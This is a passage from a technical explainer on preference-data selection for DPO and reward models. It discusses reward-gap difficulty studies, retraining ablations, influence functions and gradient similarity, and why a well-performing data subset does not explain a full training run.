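Several studies agree that clear preferences make better training data. *Less is More* (2025) selects pairs with large reward margins, combining several reward signals to reduce noise. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reward models and extends it to DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward.

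These studies can conflict because a small gap may mean that the two responses are almost equally good, that the label is wrong, or that the model has not yet learned a real difference. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty by treating a reward model's scores as correct. They defined easy pairs as those with a large reward gap and compared them with hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for a reinforcement learning method. Easy pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller starting models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

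This is good evidence that small-gap pairs are less useful even when their labels are right, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the advantage of easy pairs. But the conclusion is about reward gaps, which differ from how hard a pair is for a particular model. If the chosen response is a long, correct proof and the rejected one is nonsense, the reward gap is large, but a small model may still have trouble learning the pair.

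### Retraining without the suspected pairs

The most direct way to measure a pair's contribution is to retrain without it. Doing this for each of 5,000 pairs takes 5,001 training runs, including the original. Even then, one pair's effect would usually be too small to distinguish from the variation between training seeds.

Removing a group of pairs, such as all those about database queries, is more practical than removing a single pair. A comparison run should leave out a random group of the same size and train for the same number of steps, because otherwise the result may reflect having less data or less training. Each version needs several seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect takes about 63 runs with the group and 63 without it. A 4-point effect takes about four or five of each.

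It therefore helps to measure the effect on the prompts where the evaluator expects it. If five prompts in a hundred each gained 2.0 points because of the database pairs, retraining without those pairs lowers the mean score across all hundred by only 0.10, but the score on each of those five by 2.0. To avoid regression to the mean, the evaluator should choose the prompts before retraining and score fresh samples.

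Retraining without one pair at a time can also miss a real cause. If ten nearly identical pairs teach the model the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears not to matter, even though removing all ten would eliminate the gain.

### Influence functions and gradient similarity

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a pair without retraining. For training pair $j$, the estimated benefit to a set of validation pairs is

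$$I_j = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_j$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. For a model with a billion weights, this matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, so a common shortcut replaces it with the identity matrix. This leaves the dot product of the two gradients, called gradient similarity. A positive value means a gradient step on pair $j$ should also lower the validation loss.

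Even the shortcut takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, needed about ten hours on one H100 GPU to score 5,000 training pairs against 3,000 validation pairs for Llama 3.2 1B. At that speed, 60,000 training pairs would take about three days. They therefore developed two substitutes that need no gradients. For one, they train a second model on the validation pairs and measure how much lower its loss is on each training pair. This measure had a correlation of 0.77 with gradient similarity on a small Qwen model. The other substitute is the pair's current reward margin. Computing both for the Llama model took five minutes, not counting the time to train the second model.

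Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on high-scoring pairs helps. They sorted the 5,000 pairs into thirds by gradient similarity, continued training on each third separately, and measured the results on 300 test pairs. Training on the lowest third raised the test loss, while training on the middle third steadily lowered it. With the highest third, the average reward margin kept rising, but the test loss fell at first and then rose.

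They interpret the last result as overfitting, with large gains on a few test pairs and smaller margins on many others. Margins must have fallen on some pairs, because the loss on a pair always falls when its margin rises. But the averages do not show how many fell, since the mean margin and mean loss can both rise whether training helps most pairs or only a few. Suppose all reward margins start at zero. If 10% of pairs gain 12 and 90% lose 1, the mean margin rises to 0.3 and the mean loss rises from 0.69 to 1.18. If instead 90% gain 1 and 10% lose 6, the mean margin also rises to 0.3, and the mean loss rises to 0.88. The margins for individual test pairs would show how many fell.

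Gradient methods have other weaknesses when the aim is to explain a completed run:

- At the last checkpoint, a well-learned pair has a tiny weight and so a tiny estimated influence, even if it drove much of the change early on. Computing influence at several checkpoints reduces this problem.
- An average validation gradient can hide opposite effects on different examples, so tracing particular changes requires a separate gradient for each evaluated example, and the gradient of its policy margin is better than that of its loss, which shrinks as the pair is learned.
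- *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), which tested these methods on reward models, found gradient similarity better than a fuller approximation at identifying helpful examples but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones. The experiments used one small dataset.

Gradient similarity is therefore most useful for identifying training pairs that may have caused the change. An evaluator can look for pairs whose gradients align with those of the examples that changed, then retrain without them and compare the result with retraining without a random group of pairs.

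### Why a good subset does not explain the full run

The selection studies show that a model can do well with a fraction of the data, but not that the same fraction produced the gain when the model trained on everything. Suppose subsets A and B each raise the win rate by 7 points when used alone, and by 8 points together. Either subset alone appears to account for 88% of the full gain, but removing either from the full dataset costs only 1 point. Guo and colleagues' results suggest this kind of overlap, since training on the half of the prompts with low preference variance produced most of the gain that training on the other half did.

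Pairs that improve a model on their own can also make the result worse when added to other pairs. Zhang and colleagues used their two substitutes to select 64% of UltraFeedback for Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts from the same dataset, the resulting model beat the starting model 84% of the time, compared with 78% after training on all the data. Including the other 36% of pairs seemed to lower the win rate, but a model trained on those pairs alone still beat the starting model 64% of the time. Across two models, two training methods and three benchmarks, training on only the dropped pairs improved on the starting model in 11 of 12 comparisons.

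Two models with the same average gain may also have improved on different examples. A model trained on the easiest fifth of the data might gain mostly on simple questions, while one trained on everything gains the same amount mostly on harder ones. An evaluator can check this by measuring both models on the same panel and correlating their per-example effects, with a correction for noise. A close match shows that the subset is enough to produce those effects, but not that the full run needed it. Testing that requires training on the rest of the data. If the subset is the top 10% of prompts by preference variance, the evaluator would train on the remaining 90% for the same number of steps as the full run, and repeat both runs with several seeds.
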